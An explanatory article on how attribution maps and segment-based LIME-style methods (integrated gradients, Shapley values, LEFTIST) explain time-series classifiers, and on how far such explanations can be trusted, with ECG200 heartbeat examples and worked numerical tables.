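# Segment-Based Explanations and Attribution Maps for Time-Series Classifiers: How LIME-Style Methods Work and How Far They Can Be Trusted

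## Time-series classifiers, attribution maps and segment explanations

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage across a patient's chest during one heartbeat or the current a household appliance draws over a day. A time-series classifier assigns each series to one of several predefined classes, such as normal or diseased for a heartbeat, or kettle or washing machine for an appliance. The classifiers that do this well are often neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why it classified a particular heartbeat as diseased. Explanation methods instead mark the parts of the series that mattered to the decision. They either score every time point or cut the series into a few stretches and score each stretch.

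A coloured segment on a heartbeat recording looks persuasive as an explanation whether or not the classifier used that segment. Much of the research on these methods is about how to tell whether the classifier did.

### One heartbeat, and the archive it comes from

ECG200 is a small public dataset of 200 heartbeats, each a list of 96 voltage readings. Of these, 133 are normal, and it is not entirely clear what is wrong with the other 67. RDocumentation's *ecg200*, a reference page for users of the statistics language R, describes them as myocardial infarction signals, and teaching material sometimes calls them ischaemic (ischaemia is a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle). Yet all 200 beats come from a single patient's recording in a database of supraventricular arrhythmias, a different kind of heart trouble. "Ischaemic" will do as a name for the second class, but the dataset is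 not a reliable guide to cardiology.

The classifier takes a series $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$, here with $N = 96$, and outputs a probability for each class, for instance 0.90 for ischaemic and 0.10 for normal. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Some series have several channels, as when several electrodes record the same heartbeat, so the input is a table of numbers instead of a single list.

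ECG200 belongs to the UCR archive, the standard collection of test datasets for time-series classification. The archive began in 2002 with 16 datasets and grew to 128 in 2018, and at least a thousand papers have used some part of it (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). Every dataset has one fixed division into training and test series, so that other teams can reproduce a result exactly. *TimePoint* (2025), a paper on aligning time series, lists 100 training and 100 test series for ECG200. With so few test series, classifying one more heartbeat correctly raises test accuracy by a percentage point. The curators also z-normalised most of the archive's data, subtracting each series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of zero in these series is the series' average rather than zero voltage.

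The archive has known weaknesses. Its series are mostly of equal length and neatly aligned, and each belongs to exactly one class, whereas a hospital monitor also records stretches that are not heartbeats. The archive also makes cherry-picking easy, as Dau and colleagues demonstrate. They removed the first quarter of every series, ran a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training series, and reported twenty datasets on which this silly idea lowered the error. On ECG200, one of the twenty, the error fell from 0.120 to 0.110, a difference of one heartbeat. Across the 85 datasets then in the archive, the method won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. Explanation studies that use a handful of UCR datasets also deserve caution. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) lists several newer collections, including thirty new single-channel datasets that their users introduced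 to reduce reliance on UCR, and MONSTER, a repository of much larger problems.

### A score for every time point

An attribution map is a list of scores $r = [r_1, \dots, r_N]$, one for each time point of the series (and for each channel, if there are several). A positive score means the reading at that point pushed the classifier towards the class in question, and a negative score means it pushed the classifier away from that class. People usually view the map as a heatmap, with the scores as colours on or behind the line plot of the series. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reviews a range of such displays.

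The most direct way to compute a map is to remove the points one at a time. Write $f(x)$ for the probability of the class of interest. To score point $i$, replace $x_i$ with some uninformative value, run the classifier again, and record how far the probability falls:

$$r_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } x_i).$$

For a heartbeat of 96 readings, this takes 97 runs. The classifier needs all 96 numbers, so a "removed" reading is actually replaced with another value. The method can also miss readings that matter. If either of two neighbouring readings is enough for the classifier on its own, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

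Integrated gradients is a different approach for differentiable classifiers, such as neural networks, which are differentiable nearly everywhere. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ measures how fast the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly, but it can mislead when taken only at the input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would get no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

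Their remedy is to choose a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "no signal", and to collect the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$r_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance from baseline to input, which is 2, gives the correct score of 1.

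The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Along the path, $f$ changes at a rate equal to the sum of each gradient times its $(x_i - x_i')$, and integrating that rate gives the total change in $f$. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total attribution within 5% of the true change in $f$, and they advise users to check that it is close.

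According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. It gives them a unit, so a score of 0.05 is five percentage points of probability. But completeness constrains only the total, and a map that put the whole difference on the first reading would also satisfy it. Justifying the way integrated gradients splits the difference takes further axioms, such as the requirement that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. Several different sets of axioms single out the same formula, which is some evidence in its favour. However, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each of those proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the case for the formula still depends on those choices.

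The baseline is the most important of them. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for an input that carries no signal and gives a classifier output close to zero. For photographs they use a black image, and the obvious equivalent for a heartbeat is a flat line at zero. But with two classes the probabilities add up to one, so a flat line that scores near zero for "ischaemic" must score near one for "normal", and no baseline can score near zero for both. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, suspect a similar problem with removing points by overwriting them. Classifiers may learn to associate a value such as zero with one of the classes, in which case replacing the important points with zeros could strengthen a prediction instead of weakening it.

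A related worry is that the path passes through series unlike any in the training data. Every z-normalised series has a standard deviation of 1, but the series halfway between a flat line and a heartbeat is the same heartbeat at half its height, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier still returns probabilities for such out-of-distribution inputs, but they may mean little. Removing points, for example by setting one reading in a heartbeat to zero, also produces out-of-distribution inputs, and the same problem affects every method that works by altering the series.

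A third way of sharing out credit comes from game theory. The Shapley value of a unit, be it a time point or a stretch, is its average contribution to the prediction over all combinations of the other units. One way to compute it is to start from the baseline, switch the $n$ units to their real values one after another, note how much the output moves when unit $i$ gets its turn, and average over all $n!$ possible orders:

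$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \big].$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the units in $S$ have their real values. Shapley values also add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs on the input and on the baseline.

These methods can disagree even on a trivial function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output rises only when the second variable is added, and each variable comes second in half of the orderings. Removing one variable at a time gives 1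 to each, which adds up to twice the real change. All three are correct answers to slightly different questions, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values here is somewhat subjective.

### A score for every stretch

A segment-based explanation divides the whole series into a few contiguous, non-overlapping segments and gives each one a score. A simple way to get the scores is again removal, but of a whole segment at a time. LIME, the best-known method of this family, removes many different combinations of segments and fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs.

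Suppose a classifier gives one heartbeat a 0.90 probability of being ischaemic, and gives a flat line of zeros 0.30. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the two kinds of explanation might look. The map's scores represent integrated gradients, and each segment's score is the fall in probability when that segment alone is set to zero.

| Part of the heartbeat | Time points | Attribution map: range of the scores | Attribution map: total | Segment score |
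|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | 1–20 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Main spike | 21–36 | −0.04 to 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Stretch after the spike | 37–60 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Tail | 61–96 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The map's 96 scores add up to 0.60, exactly the difference between 0.90 and 0.30. The segment explanation has four scores, which add up to 0.58, but removal scores don't have to add up to any particular total. Both put most of the weight on the stretch after the spike, which is where a cardiologist looks for ischaemia. Adding up the map's scores within each segment turns it into a segment explanation. The reverse is impossible because a segment score doesn't show which of the 24 readings contributed to it. The segment explanation loses that detail, but gives the reader something to compare with a textbook. It also requires a person or an algorithm to decide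 where to cut the series, and a cut through the middle of the spike would divide its score between two segments that mean nothing by themselves.

Segments also make it feasible to compute exact Shapley values. Four segments can be kept or removed in 16 combinations, so the exact values take 16 runs of the classifier. With 96 separate time points, there are about $10^{150}$ orders in which to remove them, so the values can only be estimated by sampling a few of those orders.

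All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained classifier without changing it. Removal and LIME are also model-agnostic: they need only the classifier's outputs, so they work on any type of classifier. Integrated gradients is not model-agnostic because it needs gradients, and a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training series has no useful gradient.

### Plausible and faithful

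An explanation can be good in two different ways, which people often confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Their paper is about language models, but the argument applies unchanged to time-series classifiers. An explanation of how a heartbeat was classified is plausible if it marks what a cardiologist would mark, and faithful if it marks what the classifier relies on.

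Suppose a hospital has two ECG machines, and the one on the cardiac ward, where most of the ischaemic patients are, leaves a small voltage step in the first five readings of every recording. A classifier trained on this hospital's data could score very well by detecting the step, without using the heartbeat. A faithful explanation would then put nearly all the weight on those five readings, which come before the heartbeat has properly begun, and it would look broken to a cardiologist. An explanation that marked the stretch after the heartbeat's main spike would look excellent but be false, and the hospital would go on trusting a classifier that fails on patients from other wards.

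The hospital example is hypothetical, but people who build datasets worry about the same problem. Dau and colleagues defend z-normalisation with the example of GunPoint, a dataset that tracks actors' hands on camera. The absolute height of the hand would help a classifier a little, but only until a new recording session in which the camera had zoomed or an actor wore high heels. For a dataset on alcohol fraud, they kept all the measurements of each bottle in either the training set or the test set, so that a classifier could not score well by recognising bottles. Sundararajan and colleagues found a real case using integrated gradients, where an implausible attribution revealed that a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for was treating the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

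When a cardiologist objects to an explanation, either the explanation or the classifier may be wrong, and the objection alone doesn't show which. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they rule out comparing explanations with regions that people have marked as correct. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the model whenever the highlighting looked sensible, yet every highlight would be a false account of how the model works. Tests of faithfulness therefore mostly leave people out and instead alter the series to see how the classifier's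 output changes.

In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation consisting of four numbers inevitably loses some of what a neural network computes, so it is always possible to find an input on which the explanation does not match the network. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

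## Why attribution maps often fail to match what people see

The case for segments usually starts from a claim about people. *InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a segment-based method, argues that attribution maps do not match the way people understand a series and that a few segments would do better. Its reasoning is roughly that people prefer explanations that are both simple and informative. According to the paper, a map has too many scores to search by hand, one for every time point, and shows little of how neighbouring points relate. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single time point carries no meaning, because the patterns people recognise span many readings.

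This is a reasonable argument, but its premises are not equally strong, and the psychological one has travelled a long way from its sources.

### Where the psychology comes from

Tran and colleagues cite two works to support the preference for simple and informative explanations, neither of which tested time series. The older one, by the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993), is about how people explain each other's behaviour and circumstances. It belongs to research on explanatory coherence, the idea that people find an explanation better the more facts it covers and the fewer assumptions it needs. If someone is tired, nauseous and putting on weight, one cause that accounts for all three is a better explanation than three separate causes. "Simple" here means having few causes, and applying it to the number of values on a display is a stretch. The 96 scores on a heartbeat are not 96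 competing hypotheses, and a map with one broad hump after the main spike is a simple explanation even if many scores make up the hump.

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) is closer to the subject because its method explains neural networks. The method starts from individual words or pixels and repeatedly merges neighbours according to how strongly they interact inside the network. This produces a hierarchy of phrases or image patches, each with its own score. Singh, Murdoch and Yu applied it to sentences from film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022).

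*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes an experiment that tested hierarchical explanations on people. Eleven subjects saw explanations from two networks, an accurate one and one with randomised weights, and had to say which was more accurate. On photographs, only the hierarchical explanations helped subjects do better than chance. This is some evidence that grouping helps, but it comes from very few people and may not carry over to time series. Most people can recognise a dog's ear in a patch of a photograph but would recognise nothing in a stretch of a power-consumption curve.

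### How many scores are too many?

Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* that a series of 500 readings gets 500 scores. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gets 50,176, yet Schlegel and Keim think that heatmaps work quite nicely on images. Viewers don't read the pixel scores one by one; in a photograph of a dog, they see that the colour is on the dog. The number of scores therefore can't be the whole problem, and the premise about meaning must explain most of it.

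Menadjiev and colleagues illustrate that premise with a real heartbeat. Cardiologists divide a beat into named waves: the P wave, when the upper chambers activate; the QRS complex (the main spike), when the lower chambers activate; and the T wave, when the lower chambers recover. In this beat, two readings have the same height, +1.04, but fall in different waves. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that the two readings cannot be told apart by looking at each point alone.

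Two readings of the same height can still get different scores. With a flat baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient at each reading by the same height, but the average gradient can differ between the two positions, so one reading could score 0.05 and the other zero. Neither score shows which wave its reading belongs to or what that wave's height indicates. A cardiologist who sees "Reading 137 scored 0.05" has to work out from the shape of the line around it that the reading is in the QRS complex, whose height is the chief sign of left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber.

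Whether a reader can make sense of an attribution map depends on how it is displayed, and Schlegel and Keim's review shows that a line and a heatmap are awkward to combine. One research group replaced the line with a coloured circle for each reading, but later circles cover earlier ones and the relevant points are hard to find. Another group coloured the line itself on a scale from white to red, which makes the unimportant parts nearly disappear. A third left out the series and showed only a strip of coloured rectangles, whose patterns even people with domain knowledge struggled to explain. Putting the heatmap behind the line keeps both, but the line then looks small against the colours, and non-experts need more time to read it. Schlegel and Keim are more hopeful about drawing a pipe around the line that becomes wider and more strongly coloured where the scores are high.

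Attribution maps often place a high score right next to a score near zero, no matter how the scores are displayed. People find this baffling because they expect a network to learn patterns over time rather than isolated readings.

### Right time, wrong channel

Attribution maps may be wrong as well as hard to read. The usual reference for this is Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They built 70 synthetic datasets in which each series is a table of 50 channels by 50 time steps, so each map has 2,500 scores. They filled the tables with random signals and, in most designs, added a constant to a known block of entries for one class and subtracted it for the other. They then trained four types of network, reported results only for those with accuracy above 95%, and compared ten attribution methods, including integrated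 gradients, with a random ranking.

A network can be accurate without using the whole block, so Ismail and colleagues also overwrote the highest-scoring entries and measured how much accuracy fell. Because they had generated the data themselves, they could draw the new values from the original distribution, which few studies of real data can do. Replacing the entries with zeros would have created out-of-distribution inputs.

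The maps mostly highlighted the right time steps but did not distinguish the right channels within them. If one channel scored high at a time step, almost all the others did too, whatever their values. No attribution method stood out, and the type of network made more difference than the method. In many cases the maps were about as good as the random ranking. A steep fall in accuracy was also a poor guide to a map's quality, because the methods that caused the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision (the share of the highlighted entries that carry signal) and the lowest recall (the share of the signal that the map highlights).

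Ismail and colleagues proposed a repair, temporal saliency rescaling, which treats time and channel separately. It first blanks out one time step at a time and adds up how much the whole map changes. For the time steps where this change exceeds a threshold, it does the same with each channel. The final score is the product of the two changes:

$$r_{i,t} = \Delta_i^{\text{channel}} \times \Delta_t^{\text{time}}.$$

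One test used a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the series, and scored the maps from 0 to 1 on precision and recall combined. Rescaling raised the score of plain gradient maps from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was always in the middle of the table, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when its position varied. The rescaled maps are still poor, and each one requires computing many other maps.

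Later papers sometimes cite the benchmark for more than it found. Menadjiev and colleagues cite it for the claim that point-by-point maps are unstable and hard for domain experts to interpret, but the benchmark involved no domain experts. When Ismail and colleagues rearranged the same data into one long channel, the maps became accurate, though the paper leaves the mathematical reason open. For a single-channel heartbeat like those in ECG200, the benchmark therefore supports maps more than it undermines them. It is also not obvious that segments would have helped with the 50 channels, because a segment that spans all of them avoids identifying the wrong channel only by not identifying any.

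More recent results vary a great deal with the set-up. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports 729 experiments on real data, with different networks and training settings, in which attribution methods behaved differently depending on the dataset. Pourghasem's master's thesis, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (2025), tested maps on a synthetic problem with 3 channels and 80 time steps, where the relevant entries were again known. A version of integrated gradients adapted to time series scored 0.963 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall when the classifier was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It scored 0.791 on a recurrent network, which reads the series one step at a time. DynaMask, a method that learns which entries to mask, scored 0.005 and 0.002 on the same two networks. Maps of several channels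 therefore ranged from nearly perfect to useless on the same small, clean problem.

### The same series in a different place

Monitoring systems often cut a long recording into overlapping windows and classify each one, so the same stretch of signal can appear at the start of one window and the end of another. A reader would expect that stretch to get a similar explanation each time. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested this on five single-channel datasets, four of them from the UCR archive. They placed each series in a frame four channels wide and two-thirds longer than the series, so that it took up 15% of the frame, and filled the rest with random noise. The series sat at the start, middle or end of one channel. They trained classifiers on all three versions and compared how each map ranked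 the points of the real series.

Their measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the convolutional networks and the Transformers, τ ranged from −0.11 to 0.475 across all datasets and attribution methods, with most values close to zero. For LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, it ranged from 0.475 to 0.954, but this result is less encouraging than it looks because of where the high scores occur. The table shows the results on the Wine dataset for ablation, which removes points and records the change in output.

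| Network | Agreement between rankings (τ) | Share of the real series found (start, middle, end) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.843 | 0.103, 0.060, 0.060 |
| Convolutional network | 0.220 | 0.500, 0.487, 0.487 |
| Transformer | −0.11 | 0.949, 0.962, 0.962 |

The LSTM's maps agree with each other but mostly miss the real series. Balestra and colleagues explain that LSTMs rely on the last time steps, so the maps mark those steps wherever the series is. The Transformer's maps mark nearly the whole series but rank its points differently in each position. With ablation, the Transformer's maps behave the same way on the other four datasets, marking at least 70% of the series with τ below 0.1. The LSTM's maps also miss most of the series on two of the four, but on Italy Power Demand and Mote Strain they mark 54% to 71% of it. Integrated gradients usually marked less of the series, and never more than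 46% of it with any network.

The Transformer's row in the table is the most relevant to the choice between points and segments. If a map reliably highlights the right stretch but orders the scores within it unreliably, the stretch is more trustworthy than the individual points. This is an inference from the table, since Balestra and colleagues did not test segments, and it applies to only some combinations of network and attribution method.

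They also swapped the channel containing the real series with a channel of noise and checked whether the scores moved with the series. They call this robustness, but it does not test whether an explanation survives a small change to the series. For convolutional networks and Transformers, τ was between 0.042 and 0.680. However, they trained separate classifiers on the swapped and unswapped data, and two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different parts of a series, in which case faithful maps of the two would disagree. This doubt applies less strongly to the first test, where a single network may still treat the start of its window differently from the end.

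### What users have said

None of these experiments involved users. The two most relevant user studies are small, and neither compares an attribution map with a segment explanation of the same series.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) is about forecasting rather than classification. Sixty participants, in three groups of 20, each looked at ten forecasts of how many sales deals a company would close in a month. One group also saw a LIME explanation, another saw one based on Shapley values, and the third saw none. The explanations were short charts of the five most important inputs, such as the time sales staff had spent in meetings. Participants called the LIME chart helpful in 86 of 200 cases and the Shapley chart in 82. The group without an explanation said they understood the forecast in 7 of 200. The gap is large, but the first two groups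 were asked whether the chart had helped, while the third was asked whether they had understood the forecast.

The charts failed to help more often than not, even though they showed only five labelled inputs, so having few units is evidently not enough to make an explanation helpful. In the example that the paper discusses in detail, the two methods disagreed about which input mattered most and shared only three of their top five. Yet participants found the two kinds of chart about equally helpful, so their approval is little evidence of which was right.

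In a study in Pourghasem's thesis, twelve participants, three of them experts, judged explanations of a network that recognises activities such as walking and lying down from motion sensors. For each of 12 samples, they saw a plot of the attribution scores and two written explanations, one from a fixed template and one by a language model. When asked what had helped them most, non-experts chose the plot alone in 10% of their answers and experts in 8% (3 of 36). Both groups usually chose the plot and text together (68% of non-experts' answers and 81% of experts').

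Two findings support the perception argument. The experts preferred the plot alone only for lying, standing and sitting, where a few time steps clearly stood out. One expert also wanted the text to describe the trend in the scores as well as the importance of single time steps, which Pourghasem interprets as a need for time windows. However, non-experts rated the language model's text as more faithful than the template's, although the template was faithful by construction, which is a reason for caution about asking users at all. Pourghasem suspects that the template's poorer clarity lowered its other ratings.

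The claim that segments suit human perception better than attribution maps is therefore supported mostly by argument. The best experimental support comes from an experiment in which eleven people looked at explanations of photographs rather than time series.

### Three objections

If the problem is too many scores, one could keep the map and simplify it. Tran and colleagues' method does something like this by summing integrated gradients within each segment, so maps and segments are less opposed than the argument suggests. The Transformer results also suggest that a sum can sometimes be more trustworthy than the individual scores. But simplifying a map can't correct it if it marks the wrong place, and smoothing can distort an accurate map. The heartbeats in ECG200 are neatly aligned, so the 40th reading falls in roughly the same part of every beat, and a network could come to rely on that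 one reading. If it did, and the map gave that reading a score of 0.45 and its neighbours zero, averaging over nine points would produce nine scores of 0.05. The smoothed map would look more natural but would wrongly show the network relying on all nine readings.

A map may also look wrong because the classifier relies on something people don't expect. In the hypothetical hospital whose ECG machine leaves a voltage step at the start of each recording, a faithful map looks broken because the classifier uses that step. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* presents maps that show a network measuring heights and intervals in the ECG, and proposes using such maps to find features that doctors do not yet know about. A clinic that accepted only familiar-looking explanations would miss those discoveries. The ragged maps that concern Schlegel and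 Keim could also be accurate, though hard to read, because training a network for accuracy does not force it to use smooth patterns.

Segment scores can look clearer than they are, because opposing effects within a segment can cancel out. Suppose the first half of the main spike adds 0.20 to the probability of ischaemia and the second half subtracts 0.19. The segment's score is then 0.01, and a reader would conclude that the spike hardly mattered. Menadjiev and colleagues score whole waves, then restore some of the lost detail by spreading each wave's score over its time points. In their example, most of the QRS complex's score ends up at its peak.

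That example also shows that a clear picture does little to guard against a wrong explanation. According to the figure's caption, the network correctly finds no hypertrophy, relying mainly on the QRS complex even though the patient's age and T wave suggest otherwise. According to the main text, the network diagnoses hypertrophy despite a normal QRS complex, which makes sense because the patient is 68 and the threshold is lower at that age. The contradiction is presumably a drafting error, but both accounts seem plausible next to the same chart.

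## How LIME explains a classifier by removing segments

Removing segments one at a time has the same weakness as removing single readings. If either of two segments is enough for the classifier, both score zero. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, instead removes segments in many combinations and fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs. On text it removes words, and on photographs it removes patches of similar pixels, both of which usually mean something to a reader. A time series has no obvious equivalent, so anyone applying LIME to one has to decide where to cut the series, what to put in place of a removed segment, and which altered series count as close to the original.

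### From a series to a list of scores

LIME explains one prediction at a time:

1. Cut the series $x$ into $d$ segments.
2. Draw $n$ random masks. A mask $z$ is a list of $d$ ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a segment and 0 removes it. With four segments, the mask (1, 1, 0, 1) removes the third.
3. Build a masked copy $x_z$ for each mask, with replacement values wherever the mask has a zero.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability $f(x_z)$ of the class of interest.
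5. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original series.
6. Fit a surrogate model, a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from the masks.
7. Read the formula's coefficients as the scores of the segments.

The surrogate model has the form

$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_d z_d.$$

The formula's inputs are the ones and zeros of the mask, not the readings. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the amount the formula adds to the probability when segment $k$ stays in the series.

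Neves, Folgado and colleagues, in *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs*, give LIME's general objective as

$$\underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $G$ is a family of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the classifier near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated models. With ridge regression, a common choice, this becomes

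$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{d} \beta_k^2.$$

The first term is the squared error on each masked copy, multiplied by the copy's weight. The second pulls the scores towards zero, which keeps them from taking extreme values when there are few useful copies. The weight is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, x_z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance gets 0.02. If $\sigma$ is too small, almost no copy influences the fit. If it is too large, the explanation is no longer local. Standard LIME usually measures $D$ between the masks, so a copy that has lost a flat lead-in is exactly as far from the original as one that has lost the main spike.

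These choices cause many problems in practice. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts LIME's problems into four groups: locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency.

### A worked example with three segments

Suppose a heartbeat has three segments, A, B and C. There are only $2^3 = 8$ possible masks, so we can try them all instead of drawing at random. The classifier's outputs below are invented. The surrogate's outputs come from a fit with equal weights and no ridge penalty.

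| Segments kept | Classifier's probability | Surrogate's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.9000 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.85 | 0.8375 | 0.0125 |
| A, C | 0.30 | 0.3125 | −0.0125 |
| B, C | 0.80 | 0.7875 | 0.0125 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.7250 | −0.0250 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2000 | 0 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.1375 | 0.0125 |

When every mask occurs exactly once, there is a shortcut to the regression. A segment's score is the average probability over the four copies that keep it, minus the average over the four that don't:

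$$\beta_A = \frac{0.90 + 0.85 + 0.30 + 0.25}{4} - \frac{0.80 + 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.15}{4} = 0.5750 - 0.4625 = 0.1125$$

$$\beta_B = \frac{0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.70}{4} - \frac{0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15}{4} = 0.8125 - 0.2250 = 0.5875$$

$$\beta_C = \frac{0.90 + 0.30 + 0.80 + 0.20}{4} - \frac{0.85 + 0.25 + 0.70 + 0.15}{4} = 0.5500 - 0.4875 = 0.0625$$

The average of all eight probabilities is 0.51875. Each segment is present in half the copies, so the intercept is that average minus half the sum of the scores:

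$$\beta_0 = 0.51875 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1125 + 0.5875 + 0.0625) = 0.1375.$$

B's score of 0.5875 is the average of four increases. Restoring B raises the probability by 0.60 in each of the three cases where A, C or both are present, and by 0.55 when neither is. B therefore matters a lot to this classifier whether or not the other segments are present. The surrogate also fits well, with an R² of 0.998, which means it reproduces 99.8% of the variation in the classifier's outputs.

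B's score of 0.5875 depends on the values used to replace removed segments. The 0.15 in the last row is the classifier's output on a series made up entirely of replacement values. If those values happened to look ischaemic, that output would be higher and B's score would probably be lower, even with the same heartbeat and classifier. The score is also not a share of the 0.90 probability in the first row. The three scores add up to 0.7625, which matches neither 0.90 nor the 0.75 rise in probability from the last row to the first.

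Software often colours every reading in a segment according to the segment's score, which makes LIME's output look more detailed than it is. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the same problem with images, where LIME computes one aggregate effect for a patch and then spreads it over all the patch's pixels.

A more serious limitation is that the surrogate can only add up the separate effects of segments. Suppose the classifier needs both A and B, and gives 0.90 when both are present and 0.10 otherwise. The same calculation gives A and B 0.40 each and C zero. If either A or B is enough, so that the probability is 0.90 unless both are missing, the scores are the same. Removing one segment at a time would give A and B 0.80 each in the first case and zero in the second. LIME therefore finds evidence in the second case that one-at-a-time removal misses, but with equal weights it gives the same scores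 to two very different classifiers. The intercepts differ (−0.10 and 0.30), but a plot of the segment scores doesn't show them. R² falls to 0.67 in both cases, so a reader who checks it can at least see that the formula fits badly.

Weighting separates the two cases. If the distance is the share of segments removed and $\sigma = 0.5$, copies with zero, one, two and three segments removed get weights of 1, 0.64, 0.17 and 0.02. A and B now score 0.62 each when the classifier needs both segments, but only 0.18 each when either is enough, because the copies that have lost both get little weight. As the neighbourhood shrinks, LIME behaves more like one-at-a-time removal and again misses duplicated evidence. In the original example, the weights barely change the scores, which become 0.110, 0.599 and 0.060, because that classifier was already almost additive.

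The ridge penalty shrinks the scores less when there are more copies. With eight equally weighted copies and $\lambda = 1$, every score shrinks by a third, and B's falls to 0.39. With 1,000 copies spread evenly over the masks, the same penalty shrinks the scores by 0.4%. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change their order, but it means that the sizes of scores from different set-ups aren't comparable.

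### LEFTIST

Guillemé and colleagues published LEFTIST, the first of the four time-series versions of LIME, in 2019. The research centre FZI maintains an implementation based on their code, and FZI's *LEFTIST* documentation shows that the method changes little in LIME. By default, the implementation cuts the series into ten segments of equal length and builds 1,000 masked copies. FZI calls the segments shapelets, although LEFTIST fixes their length and position in advance and a shapelet is usually a stretch that an algorithm has picked out because it distinguishes the classes well.

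LEFTIST's main contribution is its choice of replacements. It can replace a segment with a straight line, a constant, or a stretch from another series in the dataset. The straight line, FZI's default, avoids the sudden jumps that a block of zeros would create at both ends of the gap. But if a segment is already a smooth slope, the line will nearly match it, and the segment will get a score near zero even if the classifier relies on it. Borrowed stretches look more realistic, but they can contain evidence for a class themselves. If the stretch comes from another ischaemic heartbeat, the masked copy may look as ischaemic as before.

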